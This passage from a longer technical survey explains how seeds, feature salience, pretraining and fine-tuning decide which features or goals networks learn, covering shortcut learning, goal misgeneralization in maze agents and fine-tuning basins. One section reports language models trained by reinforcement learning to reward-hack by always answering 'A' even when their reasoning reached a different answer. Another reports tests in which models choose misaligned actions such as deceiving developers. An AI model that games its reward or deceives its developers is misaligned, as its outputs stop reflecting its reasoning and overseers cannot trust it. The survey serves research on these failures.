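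In the linear model above, as in the two-weight model, penalizing the outputs can't change the balance between the features, but a different optimizer can.

### Why different seeds agree

The squared-weights model also shows how much of a head start the small feature would need. Let *s* = 2, and let the stored numbers start at *a* for the large feature and *b* for the small one. The large feature's number grows twice as fast in relative terms, so whenever the small feature's number has grown by a factor *g*, the large feature's has grown by *g*². Solving for a perfect fit shows that the small feature supplies more than half the output only if

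a < b²

If *b* is 0.1, *a* must be below 0.01, so the small feature has to start more than ten times as large. If *b* is 0.01, it has to start more than a hundred times as large. When both numbers are drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1, *a* is small enough in about 8% of runs. With a standard deviation of 0.01, it is small enough in under 1%.

Wide networks have many units that can pick up each feature, which averages out most of the remaining luck. Suppose each feature's weight is the sum of the squares of 100 parameters, initialized with standard deviation 0.01. Each sum then starts near 0.01, typically within about 14%. The small feature would win only if the large feature's sum started about a hundred times lower, which practically never happens. The seed therefore changes every parameter but not which feature wins. The bracket networks may have varied more because neither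 rule had such a large lead.

Scimeca and colleagues instead attribute the agreement to how much of weight space each solution occupies. They measured a feature's complexity as the size of the smallest ResNet that could learn to label the training images by that feature. Color required about 1,200 weights, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600, while a ResNet with 273,000 weights still could not learn orientation. According to earlier theory, random weights produce simple functions far more often than complex ones, so solutions that use color should be more common.

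They supported this by starting training from randomly shifted copies of networks that used each feature. After small shifts, networks that used shape continued to use it, but after larger ones they tended toward color. Networks that used color continued to use it after the largest shifts. The order didn't perfectly match the features' complexity, since shape survived larger shifts than scale did.

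The amount of low-loss space can't explain the linear example above, because every perfect solution there has an equally wide low-loss region around it, and training still gives the large feature most of the weight. For real images, both explanations may be right. Simple features are often also quick to learn, and the experiments do not separate simplicity from speed of learning.

Networks that rely on the same feature can still differ internally. Hermann and Lampinen compared how networks from different training runs represented the same images. Similarity between runs averaged 0.62 for networks trained to recognize shape but only 0.41 for those trained to recognize texture, which was harder to learn.

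### Availability against predictivity

A feature's influence on a network depends on its predictivity (how often it predicts the correct label) and its availability (how easily the network can extract it). Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, varied the two separately. They embedded two features in 100-dimensional inputs and made one more available by multiplying it by a constant. The less available feature predicted the label 90% of the time. With a large enough constant, networks relied mainly on the more available feature even when it predicted the label less often. This bias grew with network depth and was larger with nonlinear neurons than with linear ones.

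Size had the same effect in images. When the colors of a circle and a smaller square both predicted the label, a ResNet-18 relied more on the circle's color, even when the square's color was the better predictor. The pattern also appeared in photographs of birds, where a network had to recognize the bird but the background usually matched it. Shrinking the background or removing its color improved accuracy on birds in unusual places.

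For wide two-layer ReLU networks, Hermann and colleagues derive a trade-off between a feature's scale and how well it predicts the class. Let *a* be the feature's scale and μ the distance of each class's average from zero, in standard deviations. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product *a*μ. For example, a feature with *a* = 3 and μ = 1 predicts the class correctly 84% of the time, and one with *a* = 1 and μ = 2 does so 98% of the time. The products are 3 and 2, so the network is more sensitive to the less reliable feature. The derivation approximates the network's kernel, and the difference in sensitivity appears only in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure, so the result predicts the direction of the bias better than its size.

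They also prove that linear networks have no availability bias, but this result depends on how they measure sensitivity. In their own formulas, equally predictive features contribute to a linear network's output in proportion to the square of their scale, just as features of size 2 and 1 contribute 4 to 1 in the linear model above. Their linear networks were probably nearly unbiased because each feature was sometimes wrong. The two classes then overlap, and the training loss itself determines how much weight each feature gets. A nonlinear network can memorize the exceptions, in which case the loss no longer determines those weights.

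Availability is also hard to measure independently. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that its measure of a shortcut's availability rose when the shortcut agreed with the label more often, so it partly reflected predictivity. The measure could also miss a shortcut that the network learned later than another one.

More data can overcome a preference for simple features, but only if the complex feature predicts better. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) models a network as minimizing the total number of bits needed to describe a rule and correct its predictions. If a rule takes L bits to describe and D bits per example to correct, the total for N examples is L + ND. Suppose a simple rule takes 100 bits to describe and 0.1 bits per example to correct, while a complex rule takes 1,100 bits to describe and needs no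 correction. The complex rule has the lower total after 10,000 examples. If neither rule needs correction, the simple one has the lower total for any number of examples.

In tests on colored digits, networks switched features in the order this model predicted. More data sometimes made the networks less robust, because they began to use complicated watermarks that predicted the training labels but might not carry over to new data. When two features both fit the training labels perfectly, the model predicts that more data of the same kind won't change which one the network follows in a test where they conflict.

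### Sharpness-aware training

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) moves the weights a small, fixed distance ρ uphill on the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies the resulting step to the original weights. It is meant to find flatter minima, but Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, found that it also helps networks learn redundant features.

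They trained networks with SGD and with SAM, then fitted a new linear classifier to the last layer to recognize each feature separately. The error for the harder feature fell in all four datasets:

| Dataset | Harder feature | Error after SGD | Error after SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, faces | Gender | 20.9% | 15.1% |
| Waterbirds | Background | 21.8% | 19.7% |
| Digits with photographs | Photograph | 12.7% | 10.2% |
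| Digits with clothing | Clothing | 11.6% | 10.5% |

The improvements for backgrounds and clothing are no larger than the variation between runs. These tests also measure what a retrained last layer can extract, so they don't establish that the original networks' outputs would differ in a conflict test.

Part of the mechanism is visible in a network whose output is the sum of an easy feature and a hard one, each multiplied by a last-layer weight. Suppose both weights are 1, and on some example the features have values 3 and 1. SAM's uphill step lowers the weights by amounts in the ratio 3 to 1. With a step length of ρ = 0.5, they become about 0.53 and 0.84. The signal reaching the earlier layers for each feature is proportional to its last-layer weight, so the hard feature now gets about 1.6 times as much as the easy one. Springer and colleagues find that SAM also spreads the gradient more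 evenly over the training examples, so those the network already classifies well keep contributing.

Bringing out neglected features doesn't necessarily make the final system more reliable. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) also used the digits stacked on photographs, training networks in rounds and blocking the strongest directions in their weight matrices. Networks from later rounds extracted more information from the photographs. But on a broader test with unfamiliar images, groups of networks trained this way did no better than groups that differed only in their random seeds.

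### A language model rewarded for answering A

A language model can learn where the correct answer appears instead of how to work it out. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (August 2026) turned 1,266 school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions. They trained open-weight models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers. The correct answer was always option A in one version of the training set, while its position varied in the other. They tested the models on 135 new questions with the answers shuffled.

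After training with shuffled answers, Qwen2.5-1.5B got about 67% of the test questions right and chose A 33% of the time. When the correct answer was always A in training, it got 26% right and chose A 99% of the time. Llama 3.1-8B also switched to almost always choosing A, but the larger Qwen2.5 models largely kept solving the problems.

Some models still worked out the right answer but chose A anyway. On 66% of the test questions, a language model judge found that Qwen2.5-3B's reasoning supported the correct answer but its chosen option was wrong. A check that looked only for the correct final number in the reasoning gave 19%. By both measures, some of the mathematical ability remained, although the answers no longer depended on it.

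Solving each problem and always choosing A would both earn full reward for a model that never made mistakes, but these models did make mistakes, so always choosing A earned more. Training also favored this shortcut by starting with a stage in which models had to answer with only a letter, leaving no room to work out the problem. These facts may also explain why the larger Qwen2.5 models resisted the shortcut, since a model that already solves nearly every problem gains little by switching.

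The habit of choosing A sometimes carried over to other subjects. On 50 questions from biology, logic and other fields, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77% of the time on average after the biased training and 27% after the shuffled training. In a single test that offered a harmful option and honest work, it chose the harmful option in 84% of samples when that option was A and never when it was B, so the difference came from the option's position rather than a preference for harm.

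Mishra and colleagues then trained the biased models for 200 more steps with shuffled answers. Several recovered on the mathematics questions, but two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of the questions from other subjects.

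## Maze agents trained on one goal and then another

Some of the language models trained to answer A kept doing so even after further training stopped rewarding it. Mazes allow a more systematic test of how earlier training shapes later preferences, because researchers can train an agent to reach one object, then another, and then have it choose between objects. The question comes from research on goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

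In the best-known example, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021) trained agents to play the video game CoinRun on levels where a coin always lay at the far right end, so running right earned the same reward as getting the coin. When they moved the coin, the agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. When the researchers made the end wall passable, agents that reached it went through in all 114 trials, so they had apparently learned to go right rather than to reach the wall. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

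*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes such failures as another case where different weight settings all do well in training, and inductive biases and random effects determine which one the network ends up with. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training in an environment that fits two goals may produce an agent with the wrong one. Neither result lets us predict which goal a given agent will learn.

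### 298 agents and 276 choices

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to make that prediction from an agent's training history. Each agent receives an image of an 8 × 8 maze and moves one square at a time. Reaching the goal object gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives a reward of −0.1. The goal has one of three colors (black, red or blue) and one of four shapes (cross, diamond, plus or ring), which gives 12 possible objects.

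They trained one agent on each of 12 objects for 3 million steps. They then trained a separate copy of each agent on each red or black object for another 3 million steps, which gave 96 two-stage agents. In another 190 training pipelines, some mazes also contained a distractor, an object that had no effect on the reward. This made 298 agents in total.

The tests used 24 objects, including a color and two shapes that had never been part of a goal. Each agent faced each of the 276 possible pairs in 100 mazes. Brown and Young recorded which object the agent reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. Agents trained without distractors had never seen two objects in the same maze, so their reward had never depended on choosing between objects.

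A single ranking of the objects describes most of an agent's choices, although such agents could easily have had inconsistent preferences, such as crosses over rings, rings over diamonds and diamonds over crosses. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system from chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs. This result doesn't show that the network contains anything like a ranking.

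### What the agents preferred

Shape usually affected the agents' choices more than color did, but this depended on the particular features. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. The cross had the strongest effect and black the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

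Brown and Young attribute the preference for shape to the convolutional networks they used. The type of network can't be the whole explanation, because Langosco and colleagues also used convolutional networks and their agents preferred color. After learning to reach a yellow line, those agents chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The image classifiers in the previous section also relied on color. Which feature a network relies on probably depends on how easily it can detect each one in the particular images.

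On average, agents trained on one goal and then another kept their preferences from the first stage. One agent, trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross, still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature had helped it earn reward in the second stage.

When the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned less about the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued red more than before, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. It already headed for red objects, so it had little to learn from the cross. Psychologists call this blocking in animal conditioning, and it resembles gradient starvation in classifiers. Blocking also made the order of training matter when goals shared a feature, and agents often valued crosses much less if the cross came second. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order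 when the goals had nothing in common.

### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young reproduce these patterns with a small model that they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, *w*, and simulates how training would change them. A list φ describes each object, with a 1 for each of its two features and a 0 for the other eight. The value of an object is

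v = φ · Sw

where S is a table of numbers, the saliency matrix, that sets how quickly the agent comes to value each feature and how much training on one feature affects another. With only the goal in the maze, the model's probability of reaching it is

π = e^v / (1 + e^v)

Training increases the objective

J = π + τh(π), with h(π) = −π log π − (1 − π) log(1 − π)

The first term rewards reaching the goal. The second is largest at π = 1/2, so it stops the agent from becoming certain to reach the goal, and τ sets its strength. The chain rule gives the gradient:

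∇J = (1 − τv) π(1 − π) Sᵀφ

Everything in front of Sᵀφ is a single number, so during one stage *w* can move only along the direction Sᵀφ. It stops when v reaches 1/τ. If *w* starts the stage at w₀, it therefore ends at

w = w₀ + [(1/τ − φ · Sw₀) / |Sᵀφ|²] Sᵀφ

The settings of *w* that give the goal a value of 1/τ form a plane, which is nine-dimensional when *w* has ten numbers. The direction Sᵀφ is perpendicular to this plane, so each stage projects *w* onto the plane and leaves the part of *w* along it unchanged. Linear regression does the same with Sᵀφ as the training input and 1/τ as the target. This exact formula no longer applies when the maze contains a distractor, because the gradient then has a second component.

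In a small example, S leaves every feature unchanged, so an object's value is the sum of two numbers. τ is 0.5, so training stops at a value of 2. All the numbers start at zero. In the first stage the goal is a red diamond, and red and diamond each rise to 1. In the second stage the goal is a red cross. It already has a value of 1 from its color, so the remaining 1 splits equally between red and cross, which end at 1.5 and 0.5, while diamond stays at 1.

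| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both goals at once | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

In the second row, the diamond keeps its value (persistence), and the cross gets only half the value it would have had without the first stage (blocking). If offered a blue diamond and a blue cross, this agent would reach the diamond first 51% of the time and the cross first 31%, even though its latest goal was a cross. With the stages in the opposite order, it would prefer the cross. If the first goal had been a blue diamond instead, all four features would have ended at 1 in either order.

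The entries of S set how salient each feature is. If the entry for cross were 2 instead of 1, training on a red cross alone would give cross a value of 1.6 and red 0.4, the same four-to-one split as between features of size 2 and 1 in the linear classifier. In the matrix that Brown and Young fitted to their agents, the corresponding strengths are 8.9 for cross, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamond and 1.6 for black. These strengths fit the two agents described earlier, since red is weaker than cross but stronger than diamond.

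In this model, the latest goal fixes one combination of the ten numbers and leaves the other nine directions flat, so the training history determines where the agent ends up along them, no matter how long the last stage lasts. Real networks may behave differently. Brown and Young suggest that much longer training might weaken the influence of salience and earlier goals. They did not measure which directions in the networks' weights were flat, so the ten numbers summarize behavior and may not correspond to anything inside the network.

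### How much the order explains

The full model has 57 adjustable constants, shared by all 298 agents. Brown and Young used the KL divergence to compare the model's predictions with the agents' choices. This divergence measures the gap between predicted and observed probabilities and is zero when they match exactly.

| Prediction based on | Average gap | More frequent choice predicted |
|---|---|---|
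| All stages in order | 0.151 | 87.7% |
| All stages, ignoring order | 0.153 | 87.1% |
| Last stage only | 0.204 | 77.3% |
| Equal probabilities | 0.368 | – |
| Each agent's own choices, with values for features | 0.125 | – |

The model in the last row fits the value of each feature to each agent's observed choices instead of predicting it, so its result is the best that any model of this kind could achieve. The full model closes 89% of the gap between equal probabilities and that limit, the version that ignores order closes 88%, and the version that uses only the last stage closes 67%. Knowing which goals an agent has trained on is therefore important, but knowing their order adds very little on average.

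This partly reflects the choice of goals. Of the 96 two-stage pipelines without distractors, only 40 have goals that share exactly one feature, the case where order matters in the simple example. The goals share nothing in 48 pipelines and are identical in 8. Including order helped more in a harder test, where Brown and Young fitted the constants only to single-stage agents and then predicted the two-stage ones. The average gap was 0.185 with order and 0.202 without it.

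The accuracy figures also make the model look somewhat better than it is. When Brown and Young excluded cases where the agent reached neither object and compared only the relative preference for the two, the full model was right 79.0% of the time. The model assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values, which suits objects defined by color and shape but might not suit more complicated goals.

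### Differences between seeds

Brown and Young trained each pipeline with one seed, using one architecture, one training algorithm and one kind of maze. They argue that the many similar pipelines partly make up for having one seed each. This is reasonable for the averages, since a pattern across dozens of pipelines is unlikely to come from a few unusual runs. But the 96 two-stage agents came from only 12 first-stage agents, and a quirk in one of those could carry over to all eight of its copies.

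The study ran each training pipeline only once, so it can't show how much two agents with the same training history would differ. The errors in the model's predictions may come partly from chance differences between runs and partly from faults in the model, and the study can't separate the two. Individual results, such as the red-diamond agent's preference for red, might also have been different with another seed.

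Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, provide the missing kind of evidence for a similar task, a simplified version of the maze with the yellow line. They trained over 1,000 agents. Within each experiment, the agents differed only in their random seed, which determined both the starting weights and the training mazes.

Most of the 100 agents trained to reach a yellow line strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as Langosco and colleagues had found. When the alternative was a green line, many agents preferred the line and others still preferred the gem. The agents see an image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both the red and green channels, so an agent can find a yellow line using either one. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that agents relying on the green channel go for the green line,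 while those relying on the red channel go for the gem. If so, the agents that seem to prefer the line for its shape are responding to its color channel.

To test this, they trained another 100 agents on mazes with black backgrounds and made them choose between a red line and a green one. The agents split about evenly, although many had no strong preference. Those that preferred green to red also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, and the first preference explained 56% of the variation in the second. At least one agent didn't fit this pattern and preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the gem.

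Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. A study with one seed per setting would almost certainly miss such an agent.

The seed probably mattered so much here because the red and green channels were about equally useful, so neither had a large initial advantage. In Brown and Young's mazes, red, blue and green objects each use a single channel, so the seed may matter less. Testing this would require repeating the same pipelines with different seeds.

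### Training on levels that separate the goals

Designers can change the training levels so that the wrong goal earns less reward, instead of predicting which goal an agent will learn. Random coin placement did this in CoinRun, but designers had to know to vary the coin's position. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a method that searches for such levels automatically.

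A distinguishing level is one where an agent can pursue the proxy goal perfectly and still fall well short on the true goal. Suppose that returns range from 0 to 1, that only 1% of training levels are distinguishing, and that an agent pursuing the proxy loses 0.9 on each of these and nothing elsewhere. Its average loss is then only 0.009, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best average return may produce this agent. If every level were distinguishing, the same agent would lose 0.9 on each one.

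Their first theorem generalizes this example. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share after deployment, and let C be the shortfall that makes a level count as distinguishing. If α is at most ε, some policy comes within ε of the best average return in training, pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment, and falls more than βC short of the best return there. The theorem does not show that training will find this policy.

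The remedy is to use regret instead of average return. Regret is how far the agent falls short of the best possible return on each level. In minimax-regret training, an adversary chooses the mix of levels on which the agent's expected regret is highest, and the agent learns to reduce that regret. In the example above, the adversary would choose only distinguishing levels, and the agent's regret would be 0.9 instead of 0.009.

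According to the second theorem, any policy within ε of the lowest achievable maximum regret is also within ε of the best return on every mix of levels the adversary could have chosen. This is because, if the agent can see the whole level, some policy is optimal on every level, so the lowest achievable maximum regret is zero. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε on any mix, including the one it meets after deployment.

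The adversary has to use regret instead of return, because an adversary that minimizes the agent's return can choose levels that no agent can solve. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried minimizing return in a maze where a mouse looks for cheese. The agents failed to learn even the ordinary levels, and for most training mixes, about 80% of the stored levels were unsolvable.

They tested regret-based training in three maze environments, with distinguishing levels making up between 0.001% and 10% of the training mix. Ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels needed quite a large share of them:

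| Environment | True goal | Proxy goal | Share needed by ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

The adversaries keep a store of levels with high estimated regret and train the agent on them repeatedly. The more advanced one also edits stored levels to make similar ones. With the cheese in the corner, agents trained with every version learned the true goal when only 1% of levels were distinguishing. Agents trained with the version that edited levels and used the best possible return on each did well in all three environments, even at 0.001%.

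In practice, the best possible return is usually unknown. When the editing adversary used the highest return the agent had achieved on a level in its place, training with the adversary did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests. Distinguishing levels there have few chests, so the agent rarely gets a high return by chance, and the adversary underestimates how much better the agent could do.

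In a further experiment with the dish, where 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, agents given ordinary training gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps, much as longer training slowly settles the weights along a nearly flat direction. With even fewer such levels, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not match what most of the regret-based methods achieved in 200 million. In the main experiments, six input channels showed the dish's position and one showed the cheese's. In another experiment, each had one channel, and even ordinary training was fairly robust when few levels were distinguishing. This suggests that agents had pursued the dish partly because it was easier to detect.

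The guarantee is weaker when the agent can't see the whole level, because then some regret may be unavoidable. Beukman, Coward and colleagues point out in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) that once the agent's regret is down to the bound on all levels, the adversary chooses only levels where regret can't fall further. The agent may then stop improving on levels where it could still do better.

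Designers can use regret-based training without knowing the proxy goal in advance, but they need a correct reward on the levels that expose that goal and some way to produce those levels. When the training mix contained no levels that distinguished the proxy goal from the intended one, the adversary succeeded only if its edits could create them. In CoinRun, an adversary that could change the obstacles but never move the coin could not have separated getting the coin from running right.

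## Fine-tuned language models and what they keep from pretraining

Developers usually train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of text. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and continues training on a much smaller set of examples, such as questions with good answers. Whatever the new examples don't constrain therefore tends to keep its pretrained value.

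Suppose pretraining leaves the two-weight model at (1, −1), where its prediction for the input (1, −2) is 3. Fine-tuning on the example (2, 1) with target 5 moves the weights to (2.6, −0.2), and the prediction for (1, −2) is still 3. The calculation is the same as for random starting weights, but the part of the weights that fine-tuning leaves unchanged now comes from the pretraining data and may be worth keeping.

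### Training the last layer or the whole network

Fine-tuning for a new task often adds a new last layer, whose weights start at random values or zero. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared training only this layer with full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight.

Their theory covers a linear network with output v · Bx, where the pretrained matrix B turns the input x into features and v is the new last layer. If the error on a training example is r and the loss is r²/2, the gradient with respect to B is

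r v xᵀ

As in linear regression, the gradient has no component along a direction u perpendicular to every training input, because r v (x · u) is zero. The features Bu therefore stay fixed. Full fine-tuning changes the features only in the directions that its data span, but the new last layer applies to every input. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

The simplest case has two inputs and one feature, so the output is c(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂). Suppose the true weights are (3, −1) and pretraining has found the feature (0.6, −0.2), which has exactly the right proportions. The feature equals 1 for both (2, 1) and (1, −2), and the correct output for both is 5. If c starts at 0 and the only training example is (2, 1), gradient flow gives:

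| What training adjusts | Final c | Feature for (2, 1) | Feature for (1, −2) | Prediction for (1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Everything | 1.46 | 3.42 | 1 | 1.46 |
| Last layer first, then everything | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

All three fit the training example. Full fine-tuning does so partly by enlarging the feature for (2, 1), so c stops growing at 1.46, which is too small for an input whose feature hasn't changed. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with perfect features and a randomly initialized last layer, this kind of error persists throughout full fine-tuning, so stopping early can't remove it. But when the pretrained features are imperfect, training only the last layer may not fit the new data.

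Image classifiers showed the same trade-off. The shifted tests included photographs and paintings for a network fine-tuned on sketches.

| What training adjusts | Accuracy on images like the fine-tuning data | Accuracy on shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Last layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Last layer first, then everything | 85.7% | 68.9% |

These are averages over six ordinary and ten shifted test sets. Full fine-tuning beat last-layer training on the two shifted sets that most resembled the fine-tuning data.

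The distortion was less clear-cut in measurements than in the theory. On animal photographs, full fine-tuning moved the features by 0.0188 on average for images like the training data and by 0.0167 for shifted ones, whose features stay unchanged in the theory. Training the last layer first kept both movements below a tenth of that size, so its advantage may come largely from changing the features less overall.

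Changing a model less during fine-tuning isn't always better, as *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* found for some tasks. The training method affects how much a model changes. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites work showing that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs favors policies close to the starting model.

### A hundred fine-tuned copies of BERT

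Fine-tuned models can behave differently even when they start from the same pretrained weights. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT, an early transformer language model, 100 times on the same data. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the new last layer and the order of the examples.

The task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A model can often get the answer right with a shortcut, answering "implies" whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. But "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". McCoy and colleagues tested the models on sentences where this shortcut fails:

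| Test | Lowest accuracy | Average | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentence pairs | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Misleading prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Misleading passive | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Guessing would score 50% on the last three tests. McCoy and colleagues conclude that training could equally well end in any of many minima, so which one it reaches is "essentially arbitrary". Yet accuracy was reasonably consistent across runs in five of the six broad categories of test sentences, and every run failed on the passives. The seed mattered a great deal for some constructions, but the shared pretraining and data seem to have determined the results on the others.

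Larger pretrained models don't necessarily vary less between fine-tuning runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT on a paraphrase task. After correction for the limited number of test examples, the standard deviation of the error rate was 0.21 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one. The paper treats this variation on ordinary test data as a sign of unstable fine-tuning.

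### Separate basins from one starting point

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, examined where McCoy and colleagues' 100 models lie in weight space. They mixed the weights of two models in varying proportions, which traces a straight line between the models, and measured the loss along that line on ordinary sentence pairs. The loss stayed low on lines between the five models that did best on the word-overlap test, and on lines between the five that did worst, but it rose on lines from one group to the other. They call a region without such rises in loss a basin.

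The one-feature model shows how a single pretrained starting point can lead to two basins. Keep the pretrained feature (0.6, −0.2) and vary only the starting value of c:

| Initial c | Final c | Feature for (2, 1) | Prediction for (1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.46 | 3.42 | 1.46 |
| 1 | 1.63 | 3.06 | 1.63 |
| −1 | −1.63 | −3.06 | −1.63 |

Halfway between the first two solutions, the output for the training example is about 5.02, so the loss is almost zero. Halfway between the last two, c is 0 and the loss is 12.5. Starting values above about −0.45 lead to one basin, and lower values lead to the other.

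Pretraining narrows the possible predictions because it fixes the feature for (1, −2), which training on (2, 1) can't change. For any starting c between −1 and 1, the prediction then has a magnitude between 1.46 and 1.63. The last layer's random initialization still determines the sign. In a large network, the order of the examples can also affect which basin early training moves toward.

Models in the smaller of the two BERT basins tended to ignore word order and rely on word overlap. Those in the larger basin were more sensitive to grammar but often used a different shortcut, assuming that a sentence implies any complete clause inside it. A model's basin predicted its word-overlap score much better than the sharpness of its minimum did. In a similar experiment on paraphrased questions, models near the boundary sometimes crossed into the larger basin with more training, while those deep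 inside either basin moved further in.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the division by strategy and the division by basin as essentially the same. But Juneja and colleagues' own results show a more gradual division, in which models near the boundary behave somewhat like those on the other side. The two groups also differed in accuracy on ordinary sentence pairs.

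Juneja and colleagues cite earlier work in which image classifiers fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights tended to end in a single basin. They conclude that fine-tuning runs from a pretrained language model may instead tend to end in one of a small set of basins, depending on the seed.

### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, compared how pretraining, fine-tuning data and random seed influence a model's cognitive biases. They fine-tuned each of two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on both models' instruction datasets, with three seeds per combination. They then measured 32 biases, such as anchoring, where an irrelevant number in a question shifts the answer.

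Itzhak and colleagues found that models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. They measured this with the silhouette score, which is near 1 for tight, well-separated groups and near 0 for groups that overlap. The score was 0.104 when they grouped the models by pretraining and 0.028 when they grouped them by fine-tuning data, so even the pretraining groups overlapped heavily. The size of some biases varied considerably between random seeds, but averaging over seeds gave a more stable pattern.

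The two pretrained models also differ in architecture and size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pretraining text. Itzhak and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and might have preserved more of the original behavior, but they found the same grouping in fully fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral.

### Changing what a model reads about AI

Experiments that alter only the pretraining text give more direct evidence. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights, each on about 550 billion tokens. For two versions, they added artificial documents about AI systems, which made up about 1% of the text. They gave each model thousands of scenarios in which an AI assistant must choose between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving its developers.

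| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the artificial documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

All four models were then fine-tuned identically on conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AI. But the model pretrained on text about misaligned AI now also did better than the ordinary one. Pretraining text can therefore have a lasting effect without the model simply imitating what the text describes.

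Tice and colleagues trained one model per condition, so they couldn't measure variation between seeds, but a gap of 25 points is large. In the test, the models also chose between two written options, and the fine-tuning data targeted risks such as toxic content more than deception or power-seeking.

The effect was weaker in a more realistic setting. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of the same documents on a model similar to o4-mini. OpenAI used them in midtraining, an extra stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, and then trained the model to reason about mathematics and code. The type of document still made a difference on Tice and colleagues' questions, but a smaller one. In most chat tests, models trained on either type scored similarly, and at least as well as a model trained without the extra documents. In tests where the model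 acted as an agent, the average scores of all three models were indistinguishable.

Adding the documents late probably doesn't explain this by itself. When Tice and colleagues added the documents about well-behaved AI only in the last 1% of training before fine-tuning, the final rate of misaligned choices was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when the documents appeared throughout. OpenAI's reasoning training and its less similar tests are more likely causes.

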